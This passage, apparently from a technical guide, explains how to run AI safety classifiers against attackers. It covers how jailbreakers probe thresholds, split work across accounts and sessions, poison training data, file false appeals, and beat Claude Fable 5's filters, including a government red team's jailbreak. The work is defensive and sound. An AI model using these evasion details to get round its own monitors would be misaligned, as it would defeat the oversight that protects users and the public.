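Economists use a more careful version, which Justin McCrary published in 2008, to check whether people have manipulated their position around a cut-off. It fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side and measures the jump where the curves meet:

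jump = ln(density just above) − ln(density just below)

A clearly negative jump means that there are unexpectedly many cases just below the cut-off.

For example, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report may deposit slightly less, an offence called structuring. One deposit of $9,500 doesn't prove structuring, since a shop may have taken that much in a day, but making such deposits every week is more suspicious. Banks also add up a customer's known cash transactions over a day, so splitting $15,000 between two branches doesn't avoid the report.

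The test can raise false alarms and miss attacks. Some classifiers give many requests nearly identical scores, which creates pile-ups unrelated to attackers. Innocent people who reword a blocked request can also add to a pile-up, so reviewers should read a sample of the requests in it. An attacker who finds a disguise that lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.10 in one step will leave no pile-up.

### Making each attempt cost more

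A team can reduce *d* by making each attempt take more effort or money, so it doesn't have to lower the threshold as far. In the earlier table, reducing *d* from 0.20 to 0.10 would let the team keep 90% recall with about 34,000 fewer wrong blocks a day.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on Google's experience with spam and other abuse to advise giving as little feedback as possible, as late as possible, without confidence values or detailed error codes. An attacker who sees scores can tell whether each change helped, even when the request is still blocked. Hiding scores removes that information but makes it harder for honest developers to find out why their product keeps failing. A service could also hide that a safeguard acted at all, but then users couldn't tell a filtered answer from an ordinary bad one. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust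 defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn from the decisions.

#### Query limits and similar requests

Rate limits slow down people who are testing a filter. At 100 requests a day, the 10,000 queries in one of Lowd and Meek's tests would take a single account 100 days. But 100 accounts could send them in one day, and Bursztein says rate limits are a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and IP addresses. Strict limits also interrupt people who use coding agents all day. Limiting only flagged requests affects fewer of these people, because most users rarely trigger the filter.

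The team can also lower the threshold only for requests that closely resemble a recently blocked one. Suppose it lowers the threshold by 0.10 whenever an account resubmits a similar request. If 2,000 wrongly blocked people reword their request once, this adds at most 2,000 wrong blocks a day, compared with almost 11,000 if the team lowers the threshold for everyone. However, the service would refuse the people affected twice, which would be particularly frustrating for them.

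Attackers can avoid this by switching accounts, so the team may need to compare requests across the whole service. Checking 10 million requests against the day's 5,900 blocked ones takes about 59 billion comparisons, while checking every pair would take 50 trillion. A search index can reduce the work further. The service has to store blocked requests, which some customers don't allow, and many innocent requests will match blocked ones because they use the same popular templates.

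#### Account totals at OpenAI

Adding up flags by account can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. OpenAI introduced such checks with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and if an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk ones, it returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

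One organisation may have thousands of customers, so OpenAI recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each user, such as a hash of their email address or internal ID. OpenAI can then block one person without shutting down the whole product. It may also hold back a suspicious user's response until it has run further checks, so that innocent users still get their answer after a delay and no text appears if the response fails.

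Blocking an identifier is much harsher. OpenAI reserves it for violations it is highly confident about, and says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. The identifiers are optional, and developers must stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI says it may currently restrict identifiers over suspicious biology or chemistry activity, and offers a special access programme for some life-science work. It doesn't publish error rates for these checks, so it is hard to say how well they work.

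Counting flags per account can be unfair to specialists. Suppose a service investigates anyone with three flags in 100 requests. If errors are independent, a user with an FPR of 0.05% has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching three by mistake, while a chemist with an FPR of 1% has an 8% chance. Among a million ordinary users and 10,000 such chemists, the service would wrongly investigate about 20 ordinary users and 800 chemists. A person should therefore check what the flagged requests have in common before the service bans anyone.

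Determined attackers also hide behind many accounts, or behind other people's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that divided its work on guided weapons among many sessions, so that no single session showed what it was building. In another case, one account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A total for such an account combines the requests of all those customers. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common these methods are.

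Blocked requests can still be useful leads. In May 2026, a blocked request for help with a grant application on a dangerous virus led Anthropic to discover a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer had also arranged for other companies' models to answer prompts that Claude would refuse. If attacks disappear from a company's logs, the attackers may have moved to a more permissive model.

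#### Delaying enforcement

If a service bans an account immediately after a harmful request, the attacker can guess what caused the ban. Weekly bans reveal less, because someone who sends 20 test requests a day will have sent 140 by the end of the week and won't know which of them led to the ban. The delay also gives investigators time to find connected accounts.

Delaying a ban lets an attacker keep using the service, so the team should still block dangerous requests immediately and delay only the action against the account. Even that is too risky if the attacker is getting some dangerous answers past the filter. Warnings involve a similar trade-off because they give an honest developer time to find the customer responsible but reveal to a dishonest one that the service has noticed.

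#### Random thresholds

Random decisions make each answer a less reliable clue for attackers. Braverman and Garg show that randomness can discourage manipulation if a small change in score changes the chance of success only slightly, because manipulating the score is then not worth the effort. But once people stop manipulating their scores, the defender can do better by returning to a fixed threshold, so it may be tempted to break its commitment to randomize.

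Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who chooses at random between two classifiers, using the first with probability *p*. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of requests, the attacker's best copy will be wrong on a share

Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Randomizing between two classifiers protects most when the defender uses each half the time, and it gives no protection if the classifiers always agree. In tests on email, randomization helped less as the defender used more training data, probably because the two classifiers became more alike. Vorobeychik and Li found that using each classifier equally often is best against highly targeted attacks, but using only the better one is usually best against indiscriminate attacks.

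Randomizing the threshold makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose the live service picks a random threshold between 0.46 and 0.66 for each request. The average is still 0.56, but benign requests are much more common at lower scores, so the FPR rises by about 24%, to 0.062%. Recall also falls slightly, since more harmful requests lie just above 0.56 than just below it.

Attackers can also retry until a request gets through, as they can when a service releases blocked requests at random. Retrying lets them estimate the underlying score too, because the average of 100 answers is ten times as precise as a single one. Making only one random draw per account would again prevent this, unless the attacker has many accounts.

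Bursztein also recommends combining different kinds of detection. Gmail uses an account reputation system alongside several classifiers, so a spammer has to get past all of them with the same message. An AI service could similarly combine the request's score with the account's history, though each extra check can add false positives.

### False reports

Some attackers try to change the filter instead of finding a way past it. Bursztein says the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping Gmail will learn from the reports. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Attackers also use feedback to harm others. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings.

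An AI service could face the same problem with appeals. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 people wrongly blocked each day appeal, and an attacker uses 400 accounts to claim that harmful requests were harmless. If the team labels every appealed request benign, 80% of those labels will be wrong. Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional example. Neither measure helps here, because each account sends only one appeal.

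Weighting appeals by each user's record works better than counting them equally. Suppose 100 honest appeals come from established users with accurate past reports, weighted at 0.8 each, and 400 false ones come from new accounts, weighted at 0.05 each. The honest appeals then total 80 and the false ones 20, so the attacker's share falls from 80% to 20%. But honest newcomers also count for very little, and attackers can buy old accounts or build a good reputation with accurate reports before they start lying.

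Bursztein advises checking whether reports are authentic rather than letting them lead directly to a penalty. An AI service can usually check an appeal by reading the blocked request, so appeals should help decide which cases reviewers read, and the reviewers should provide the labels. Even a large number of false appeals would then mostly waste reviewers' time, although it could also keep them from reading genuine appeals.

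### Poisoned training data

Attackers can corrupt a filter even when every label is correct. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using SpamBayes, a popular spam filter that learns which words are typical of spam. The attacker sends spam containing a huge number of ordinary words. The owner correctly labels it as spam and retrains the filter, which then starts to treat those words as suspicious wherever they appear.

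When such messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. People would then stop using it, and the attacker's other spam would get through. The attack was easier to notice than the 1% figure implies, because each message was very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

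Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack on particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a legitimate message changed its classification 60% of the time. This test used 300 attack messages and only 20 targets, so the exact figure is uncertain.

An AI service that retrains on blocked attacks can have the same problem. If attackers fill harmful requests with language that chemistry teachers use, the next classifier may block more chemistry teachers. Their complaints would pressure the team to raise the threshold, much as flooding a fixed quota pushes its threshold up. The classifier can also become too permissive if the team labels every request that passed as benign, because each successful attack then trains the classifier to let similar ones through.

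#### Why moving the threshold isn't enough

Nelson and colleagues tried to repair SpamBayes after the attack by recalculating the two thresholds it uses to divide mail into legitimate, unsure and spam. They trained the filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. With the new thresholds, the filter classified no legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the data.

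A new threshold can correct for an attack that raises every score by the same amount, because the ranking of requests stays the same, but it can't correct for an attack that changes the ranking. A team whose false positive rate rises after retraining should therefore check how well the new classifier separates known attacks from benign requests before raising the threshold.

#### Testing data before using it

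Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) was a more successful defence. It checks whether a new message makes the filter worse by training a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and comparing the two versions on 50 others. It repeats this five times with different samples. On average, each attack message caused at least 6.8 more legitimate messages to lose their correct label, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught every large-dictionary attack message in the test and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

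RONI didn't catch the attacks aimed at particular messages, because they affected only mail that the victim hadn't yet received, so results on the test messages looked normal. It would also need 59,000 training runs a day in the running example, at ten runs for each of the 5,900 daily flags. That may be practical for a small word-counting filter but not for a language model, where one example would probably have too little effect to measure. A team could instead test batches of data from the same source or group of accounts, and leave out any batch that makes the classifier worse.

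Bursztein recommends a "golden" test set of attacks and benign content that a new classifier must handle correctly before launch. To protect the set from outside influence, the team's own staff should choose and label the cases and keep them out of the training data. The benign part has to be about as large as the sample used to set the threshold. Bursztein also suggests comparing the new classifier's decisions with the old one's on the same traffic, which can reveal changes that the test set doesn't cover. If the new classifier starts passing requests about one toxin, reviewers can read those requests and trace the training examples behind the change.

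## Deciding when to move the threshold, add a rule or retrain

A team that knows what has changed in its traffic can respond in three ways. It can move the threshold, which works immediately but reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. It can add a rule that stops one known attack, for example by blocking every request that contains a particular jailbreak's opening sentence. Or it can retrain the classifier, which can reduce both kinds of error but takes longer.

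| What has changed | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of the same kind become more common | Lower the threshold under the cost rule, or leave it alone under an FPR cap | The classifier still ranks requests as well as before |
| Benign requests all score higher | Raise the threshold | The ranking is the same, but the scores have shifted |
| One popular jailbreak gets through | Add a rule | A lower threshold would affect everyone |
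| Many different attacks get through | Retrain, perhaps with a lower threshold in the meantime | The ranking has got worse |

Suppose a new jailbreak appears in 300 requests a day, all scoring about 0.40 on Berlin's converted scale, and the threshold is still 0.56, as in the running example. Lowering the threshold to 0.36 would catch them, but wrong blocks would rise from 5,000 a day to 50,000. A rule that looks for a distinctive sentence in the jailbreak might stop 290 of the 300 and wrongly block ten people who were only quoting it. The rule is far better until attackers rewrite the sentence, which might take an afternoon. Retraining could teach the classifier to recognize the rewritten versions, but collecting examples, training and testing might take a week.

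A rule can also limit which requests a lower threshold applies to. If the jailbreak always asks the model to play a character, and 2% of benign requests do the same, the team can lower the threshold to 0.36 only for requests that ask for this. If the benign ones score like other benign requests, this adds about 900 wrong blocks a day, compared with 45,000 if the team lowered the threshold for all requests.

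Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011) describe similar rules in *Facebook Immune System*. One moves a message to the spam folder only if it contains a link, a fake-account classifier scores it above 0.41, and a bad-link classifier scores it above 0.74. They found that such conditions could greatly improve precision with little loss of recall. Even a classifier that did poorly on general traffic could be very accurate within a narrow part of it.

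### How quickly attackers move

Stein and colleagues divide an attack into four phases. During "Attack", the defender hasn't noticed the attack. During "Detect", the defender has noticed but is still preparing a response. During "Defense", the response works and the attacker hasn't yet realized it. During "Mutate", the attacker is changing the attack to get around the response. Most of the damage happens during Attack and Detect, so the defender tries to shorten those phases and lengthen the other two.

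In one phishing campaign, attackers sent Facebook users links to a fake login page, took over the accounts of people who fell for it, and used those accounts to send more links. Facebook's system detected the campaign in its eighth hour and began returning accounts to their owners, which reduced the number of phishing messages. If Facebook had waited for a classifier that retrained once a day, the attack could have continued unchecked for many more hours.

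Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than precision and recall. They would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow on the same attack affecting 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, waiting a day raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 1,000.

Jailbreaks may spread more slowly than phishing, because people have to share them. But if attackers send ten requests using a new jailbreak on its first day, and the number doubles daily, they will send 1,270 in the first week. A rule that starts after three days can stop 1,200 of them, while a rule that starts after six days can stop only 640.

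A response also lasts longer if it depends on something that attackers find hard to change. Phishers got around Facebook's text filters by adding punctuation, HTML tags and images. When Facebook began using IP addresses as well, the phishers needed botnets and networks of proxy servers. An AI service could look for payment details that several suspicious accounts share, since getting a new card is harder than rewording a message.

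Card companies also use both faster and slower responses to fraud. At the company that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, investigators write blocking rules by hand to counter new kinds of fraud and remove rules that cause too many false alarms. They can't edit the statistical model, which is usually retrained only at the end of the day, when enough new labels have arrived.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

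Nobody can label a whole week's traffic by hand, so Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested whether a classifier could label its own training data. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from WildChat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where people shared and voted on them. The researchers sampled ten templates a day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes quickly, and added harmful requests to them, so the daily mix of jailbreaks is partly simulated.

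They trained a small language model on human labels for the first month. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. In the self-labelling version, the classifier labelled each week's prompts, the team added them to the training data as if every label were correct, and the retrained classifier handled the following week. The results at an FPR of 0.1% were:

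| After the first month | Recall |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on the classifier's own labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt | 99.7% |

Self-labelling cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as having people label everything. It worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Each week's attacks were similar enough to earlier ones for the classifier to label nearly all of them correctly, and training on those labels allowed it to detect the new wording before the attacks changed again.

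The method needs enough human labels at the start and frequent retraining. With only one week of human labels, the self-trained classifier couldn't reach an FPR of 0.1%. At 0.3%, its recall was 97.3% with weekly retraining but 95.5% with retraining every two months, which was no better than never retraining. Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing power by retraining on only the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about. At an FPR of 1%, this reduced recall from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a classifier that was never retrained.

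Self-labelling fails on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack methods that weren't in the dataset. The self-trained classifier caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that got a harmful answer and 14% of the GCG ones. If attackers sent 300 such prompts a day and the classifier caught 10%, the other 270 would enter the training data labelled benign. The next version would learn to let them through, as can happen when a team retrains only on traffic that passed.

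Piet and colleagues propose a separate check, active monitoring, to find new attacks. When a moderation tool flags an answer as harmful, a language model separates the jailbreak from the request inside it. The system then tries the same jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it counts the prompt as a jailbreak. This caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG ones, but its false positive rate was about 1%, or 100,000 wrong flags a day on the running service. Active monitoring is better suited to finding leads for analysts than to labelling training data automatically.

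Results are likely to be worse on a live service, for two reasons. The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. Jailbreaks also made up 17% of its data, so more than 99% of the flags at an FPR of 0.1% were correct. In the running example, only 15% of flags are correct, and a day's self-labels would mark 5,000 benign requests as harmful along with the 900 real attacks. Training on these labels would teach the classifier to repeat its mistakes, so reviewers would have to check the flags first.

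### Learning from quick and slow labels

Reviewers can label flags within a day, but labels for missed attacks may take weeks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues faced the same problem with card fraud and found that a system should learn from quick and slow labels separately.

"Credit Card Fraud Detection: A Realistic Modeling and a Novel Learning Strategy" (2018) used more than 75 million card transactions and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. It trained one model on the investigators' recent labels and another on older transactions whose labels had since arrived, then averaged the two fraud probabilities. This produced more precise alerts than training on all the labels together, because the many older labels then outweigh the few recent ones. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) had already reported this advantage and attributed it to a faster reaction to change.

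The 2017 study also joined transactions from different months to create abrupt changes. After the change, the share of checked cards with real fraud fell by 7.7% for the combined system and 12.5% for a model that used only delayed labels. Recent labels therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether it helps to keep them separate from delayed labels, because neither system pooled the two.

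The model trained only on investigators' labels was good at choosing which cards to check, but by far the worst at ranking all transactions. Most of its training data came from suspicious cards. An AI service that trains a model on reviewed flags could therefore use it to give flagged requests a second check, but shouldn't rely on it alone to score all traffic.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives less weight to cases that were more likely to be selected. The correction made the alerts less precise because the cases most likely to be selected were also the most likely to be fraudulent.

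### Repairing a filter before retraining it

Sandoval and Topcu offer a first step that takes fewer resources than retraining the whole classifier. The two probes in their monitor raise alarms and also let the system reverse any decision that is probably wrong. Across six combinations of guard model and dataset, reversing these decisions caught 29% to 81% of the harmful content that the guards had passed, but in three of the combinations it also blocked more safe content.

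The probes can estimate an error rate without labels from live traffic. If 1,000 passed requests each have a 2% chance of being harmful, about 20 of them are harmful. But this works only while the probabilities are accurate, and a change in traffic can make them inaccurate. Even before any change, the estimates were off by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on average. In the running example, if the average probability were 0.1 points too high, the estimate would be about 10,100 misses a day when the real number is 100.

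Sandoval and Topcu therefore use an alarm to start a review:

1. Label 300 recent items and refit the probes on them.
2. Test the refitted probes on another 300 labelled items.
3. Accept the repair if recall is at most 5 percentage points lower than before the change and the FPR at most 5 points higher.
4. Otherwise, add 300 more training labels and try again, up to four attempts in total.
5. If every attempt fails, retrain the classifier itself.

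In 100 simulated campaigns, with a language model supplying the labels, 79 repairs passed the test, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. When the researchers let the number of labels grow until the data ran out, 87 passed.

Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, because a repair could be accepted without improving anything. The tolerance is also far too loose for a large service. In the running example, a 5-point rise in the FPR would add 500,000 wrong blocks a day.

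Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier in one of the cases where repair had failed. Its recall rose by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs it blocked too much safe content until they also refitted the probes. The version without retraining also passed when they used a larger test set. It had failed earlier only because 300 items were too few for a reliable test. A team that relies on such a small test may retrain unnecessarily.

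They also ran five sequences of campaigns, treating the traffic after each successful repair as the new normal. Two of the sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm. A team that keeps updating its reference sample should therefore also keep an older one, so that a gradual build-up of attacks doesn't start to look normal.

### When repeated retraining settles

A new filter changes what attackers do, which changes the data used to train the next filter. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this loop settles. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

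Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers. The first, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The others describe the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimizes. It must curve upward by at least γ everywhere, and its slope must change no faster than a rate β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

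ε β / γ

If this number is 0.5, the distance at least halves with each retraining. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee is lost if any of the assumptions fails. The loss of a large neural network generally doesn't curve upward everywhere, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a language-model classifier will settle.

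A stable model has the lowest error on the data that results from its own use, but it isn't always the best model. Another model might have lower error on the data that would result from its own use.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. When the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so it learns to predict 0. Every outcome is then 1, so it learns to predict 1 again, and the cycle never ends. Always predicting ½ would give a quarter of the squared error.

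*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies how to control such loops when the data react strongly to the model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts how many attacks a day will use a given method. The team prepares for the attacks it expects, which drives attackers away, so the actual number is 1,000 minus 1.2 times the prediction. If the model starts at 500 and then always predicts the latest actual number, its next predictions are 400, 520, 376 and 549, and the swings keep growing.

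Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions during training. In this example, a penalty of 1 halves each new prediction, so the sequence becomes 500, 200, 380, 272, 337 and eventually settles near 313. This is too low, because the prediction would match the outcome only at about 455. Hardt shows how to calculate the correct value from two consecutive updates, though the calculation can fail if attackers are also changing their behaviour for other reasons.

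### A threshold that swings back and forth

Suppose attackers have a disguise that reduces recall to 70% at a threshold of 0.56 and 90% at 0.46. Every Monday, the team checks how many attacks the filter caught per day in the previous week. If the number was above 500, the team uses 0.46 for the coming week, and otherwise 0.56. Attackers can send 1,000 requests a day, but when the threshold is low, they hold back 800 of them until the following week.

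| Week | Threshold | Attacks a day | Caught | Missed | Wrong blocks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1,800 | 1,260 | 540 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 16,000 |

From the second week on, the service averages 280 misses and 10,500 wrong blocks a day. If the team had left the threshold at 0.56, the service would have averaged 300 misses and 5,000 wrong blocks. Changing the threshold every week more than doubles the wrong blocks and prevents only 20 misses a day, because most attackers wait.

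The team can stop the swings by using separate conditions for lowering and raising the threshold, which engineers call hysteresis. The team might lower the threshold as soon as the filter catches more than 500 attacks a day, but raise it only after four weeks with fewer than 50 a day. In the example, the filter still catches 180 a day in the strict weeks, so the threshold would stay at 0.46.

But attackers can wait four weeks too, so a quiet month is a weak reason to raise the threshold. It is safer to raise it once a retrained classifier catches recorded examples of the disguise at a threshold of 0.56. The lower threshold then stays in place only until retraining succeeds, and attackers can't end it by waiting.

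### Testing a change before everyone gets it

A team should first test a new filter in shadow mode, where its mistakes affect nobody. Stein and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a copy of some live traffic to a separate group of servers to check that new models were fast and reliable enough. A team can also use shadow mode to compare accuracy. If the new classifier distributes its scores differently, the team should first convert them to a stable scale.

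To compare the old and new filters, reviewers need to label only the requests on which they disagree. Suppose the new filter flags 800 requests a day that the old one passes, and 80 of those are harmful. It also passes 1,000 a day that the old one flags, and 40 of those are harmful. The new filter therefore catches 40 more harmful requests a day and wrongly blocks 240 fewer harmless ones. Labelling all 1,800 disagreements takes about 30 hours at a minute each.

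Reviewers can make this comparison without searching for the attacks that both filters miss, which is the hardest part of measuring recall. If there are 1,000 attacks a day, the new filter's recall is four points higher. Reviewers still don't know how many attacks both filters miss.

Shadow mode can't show how people react to the new filter's decisions, so the next step is a staged release. The team might apply the new filter to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then half, then everyone. As with random releases, the team should assign whole accounts instead of single requests, so that attackers can't retry a blocked request and reach the other filter.

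The size of each stage limits what the team can detect. To compare two false positive rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

benign requests. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| FPR rises from 0.05% to | Benign requests per group | Time at 1% of traffic |
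|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 47,000 | half a day |
| 0.06% | 860,000 | 9 days |
| 0.055% | 3.3 million | 33 days |

A 1% release can therefore reveal a severe failure within a day, but a day is too short to detect a small rise that would add 1,000 wrong blocks a day at full scale. If requests cluster by user, as in the earlier sampling example, the 860,000 would increase to about 2.5 million.

Shadow mode needs far less traffic than a staged release to detect a small change, because both filters score the same requests. Suppose the new filter wrongly flags an extra 0.02% of benign requests but correctly passes another 0.01% that the old filter flagged. The team could detect this net rise of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate with about 235,000 requests, and reviewers would have to label only about 70 benign requests on which the filters disagree. It makes sense to look for small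 changes in shadow mode and use the staged release to watch for appeals, retries and technical failures.

The team should decide in advance when it will switch back to the old filter. In the running example, the new filter flags about 246 requests an hour at full traffic, and chance alone would rarely push that above 310. But if the system automatically restored the old filter whenever flags passed 310, an attacker could force the switch by flooding the service with harmful requests.

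After releasing a new filter, the team can keep the old one running in shadow mode to help work out why flags have increased. If both filters flag more requests, the traffic has probably changed. If only the new one does, it may be making more mistakes or catching an attack that the old one misses. Reviewing a sample of the extra flags will usually show which.

A nine-day staged release is too slow for a rule against a fast-spreading jailbreak. The team can instead run the rule on the previous day's logs, read a sample of the matches and then switch the rule on for everyone. The team should be able to switch it off immediately if complaints rise.

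### Why a new filter looks better at first

Early results make a new filter look better than it is, because attackers developed their current methods against the old one. Stein and colleagues call this period the Defense phase. Early results can be misleading even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. Piet and colleagues assumed no evasion in their study, but after nine months the miss rate of the fixed detector they tested was about 27 times what it had been at the start.

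A staged release can make a new filter seem to deter more attacks than it does. Suppose half of all accounts have the new filter, and attackers send 500 requests a day through each half. After some refusals, they move 200 of those requests to accounts with the old filter. Attackers still send 1,000 requests a day, but the new filter now receives only 300 of them and the old one receives 700. Once every account has the new filter, attackers will no longer be able to avoid it by switching accounts and will have to find a way past it.

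The team should therefore count attacks across both groups and let red-teamers try to beat the new filter before release. It should also compare filters at the same age, such as four weeks after each release. The FPR is easier to judge early, because most benign users don't change their requests to suit a filter. A full week of traffic may be enough for that, but the team should wait at least a month before concluding that recall has improved.

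## How Claude Fable 5's filters were widened and narrowed in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had changed the model's safety filters at least four times by early September. It explained each change publicly, but mostly published how often the filters fired rather than how often they were right.

### A wide margin at launch

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking and biology. When a classifier flagged a Fable 5 request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Other classifiers screened for distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers) and for work on building frontier AI models. The cybersecurity filter was a cascade in which a probe escalated suspicious traffic to a language-model classifier.

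Anthropic set these filters to block many requests that it knew were probably benign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". It lies between clearly safe requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws that could help either a defender or an attacker. Blocking the whole band makes a harmful request less likely to get through by looking slightly milder than it is. A weak jailbreak may also unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do much harm. However, blocking the band also means more requests are wrongly blocked, as happens when a team lowers its threshold.

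The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some secondary reports give 0.05% of queries, which isn't the figure Anthropic announced. If flags were independent, the two rates would match only if sessions averaged about 100 requests. With 20 requests per session, a 5% session rate would mean the filters flagged about 0.26% of requests, five times the figure in those reports.

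Most of the sessions with fallbacks were probably harmless. If 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, as in the running example, and each session had 20 requests, at most 0.2% of sessions would contain a harmful one. With fallbacks in 5% of sessions, at least 96% of the sessions with fallbacks would have been harmless. The true share depends on how much misuse such a capable model attracts.

The filters also blocked some subjects far more than others, which the average does not show. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small outside test using 120 questions from MMLU, a broad academic benchmark. Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The filters blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and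 econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the true block rate for high-school biology was almost certainly above 80%.

Other testers had similar trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The Vals AI cybersecurity result looks very different from the MMLU result, perhaps because exam questions ask about concepts rather than how to carry out an attack.

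Anthropic had chosen to block most biology, so the classifier worked as intended when it blocked the giraffe question. But the question was harmless, so anyone measuring errors by actual harm would count the block as a false positive.

The evidence on recall at launch came from tests. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in browser software, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The attempts weren't disguised, so the 99% catch rate is a best case. The UK government's AI Security Institute attacked the filters directly. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

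### Hidden and visible safeguards

The filter for frontier AI development originally made Fable 5's answers less useful without telling the user, instead of refusing or falling back. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original system card, which lists methods such as changing the prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

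Researchers objected within hours, and by June 11 Anthropic had announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release it quickly and "with very few false positives". Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

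The technical argument for hiding the safeguard is sound but limited. Attackers can keep rewording a request after each visible fallback, so the filter also has to block the reworded versions and the innocent requests that resemble them. If the safeguard is hidden, attackers always get an answer and have to judge whether it is worse than it should be. That is slower and less certain, so the filter doesn't have to block as broadly.

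A hidden mistake does more damage than a visible one, because someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it without knowing anything is wrong. If they see a fallback instead, they can reword the request, use another model or complain. If a hidden error does the user ten times as much harm as a visible one, hiding the safeguard reduces total harm only if it prevents more than 90% of the errors. The company also loses a source of labels, because nobody can report a block they didn't notice. On the running service, 0.03% of traffic would be 3,000 requests a day. If half were innocent, 1,500 weakened answers a day would go to people who wouldn't know to appeal.

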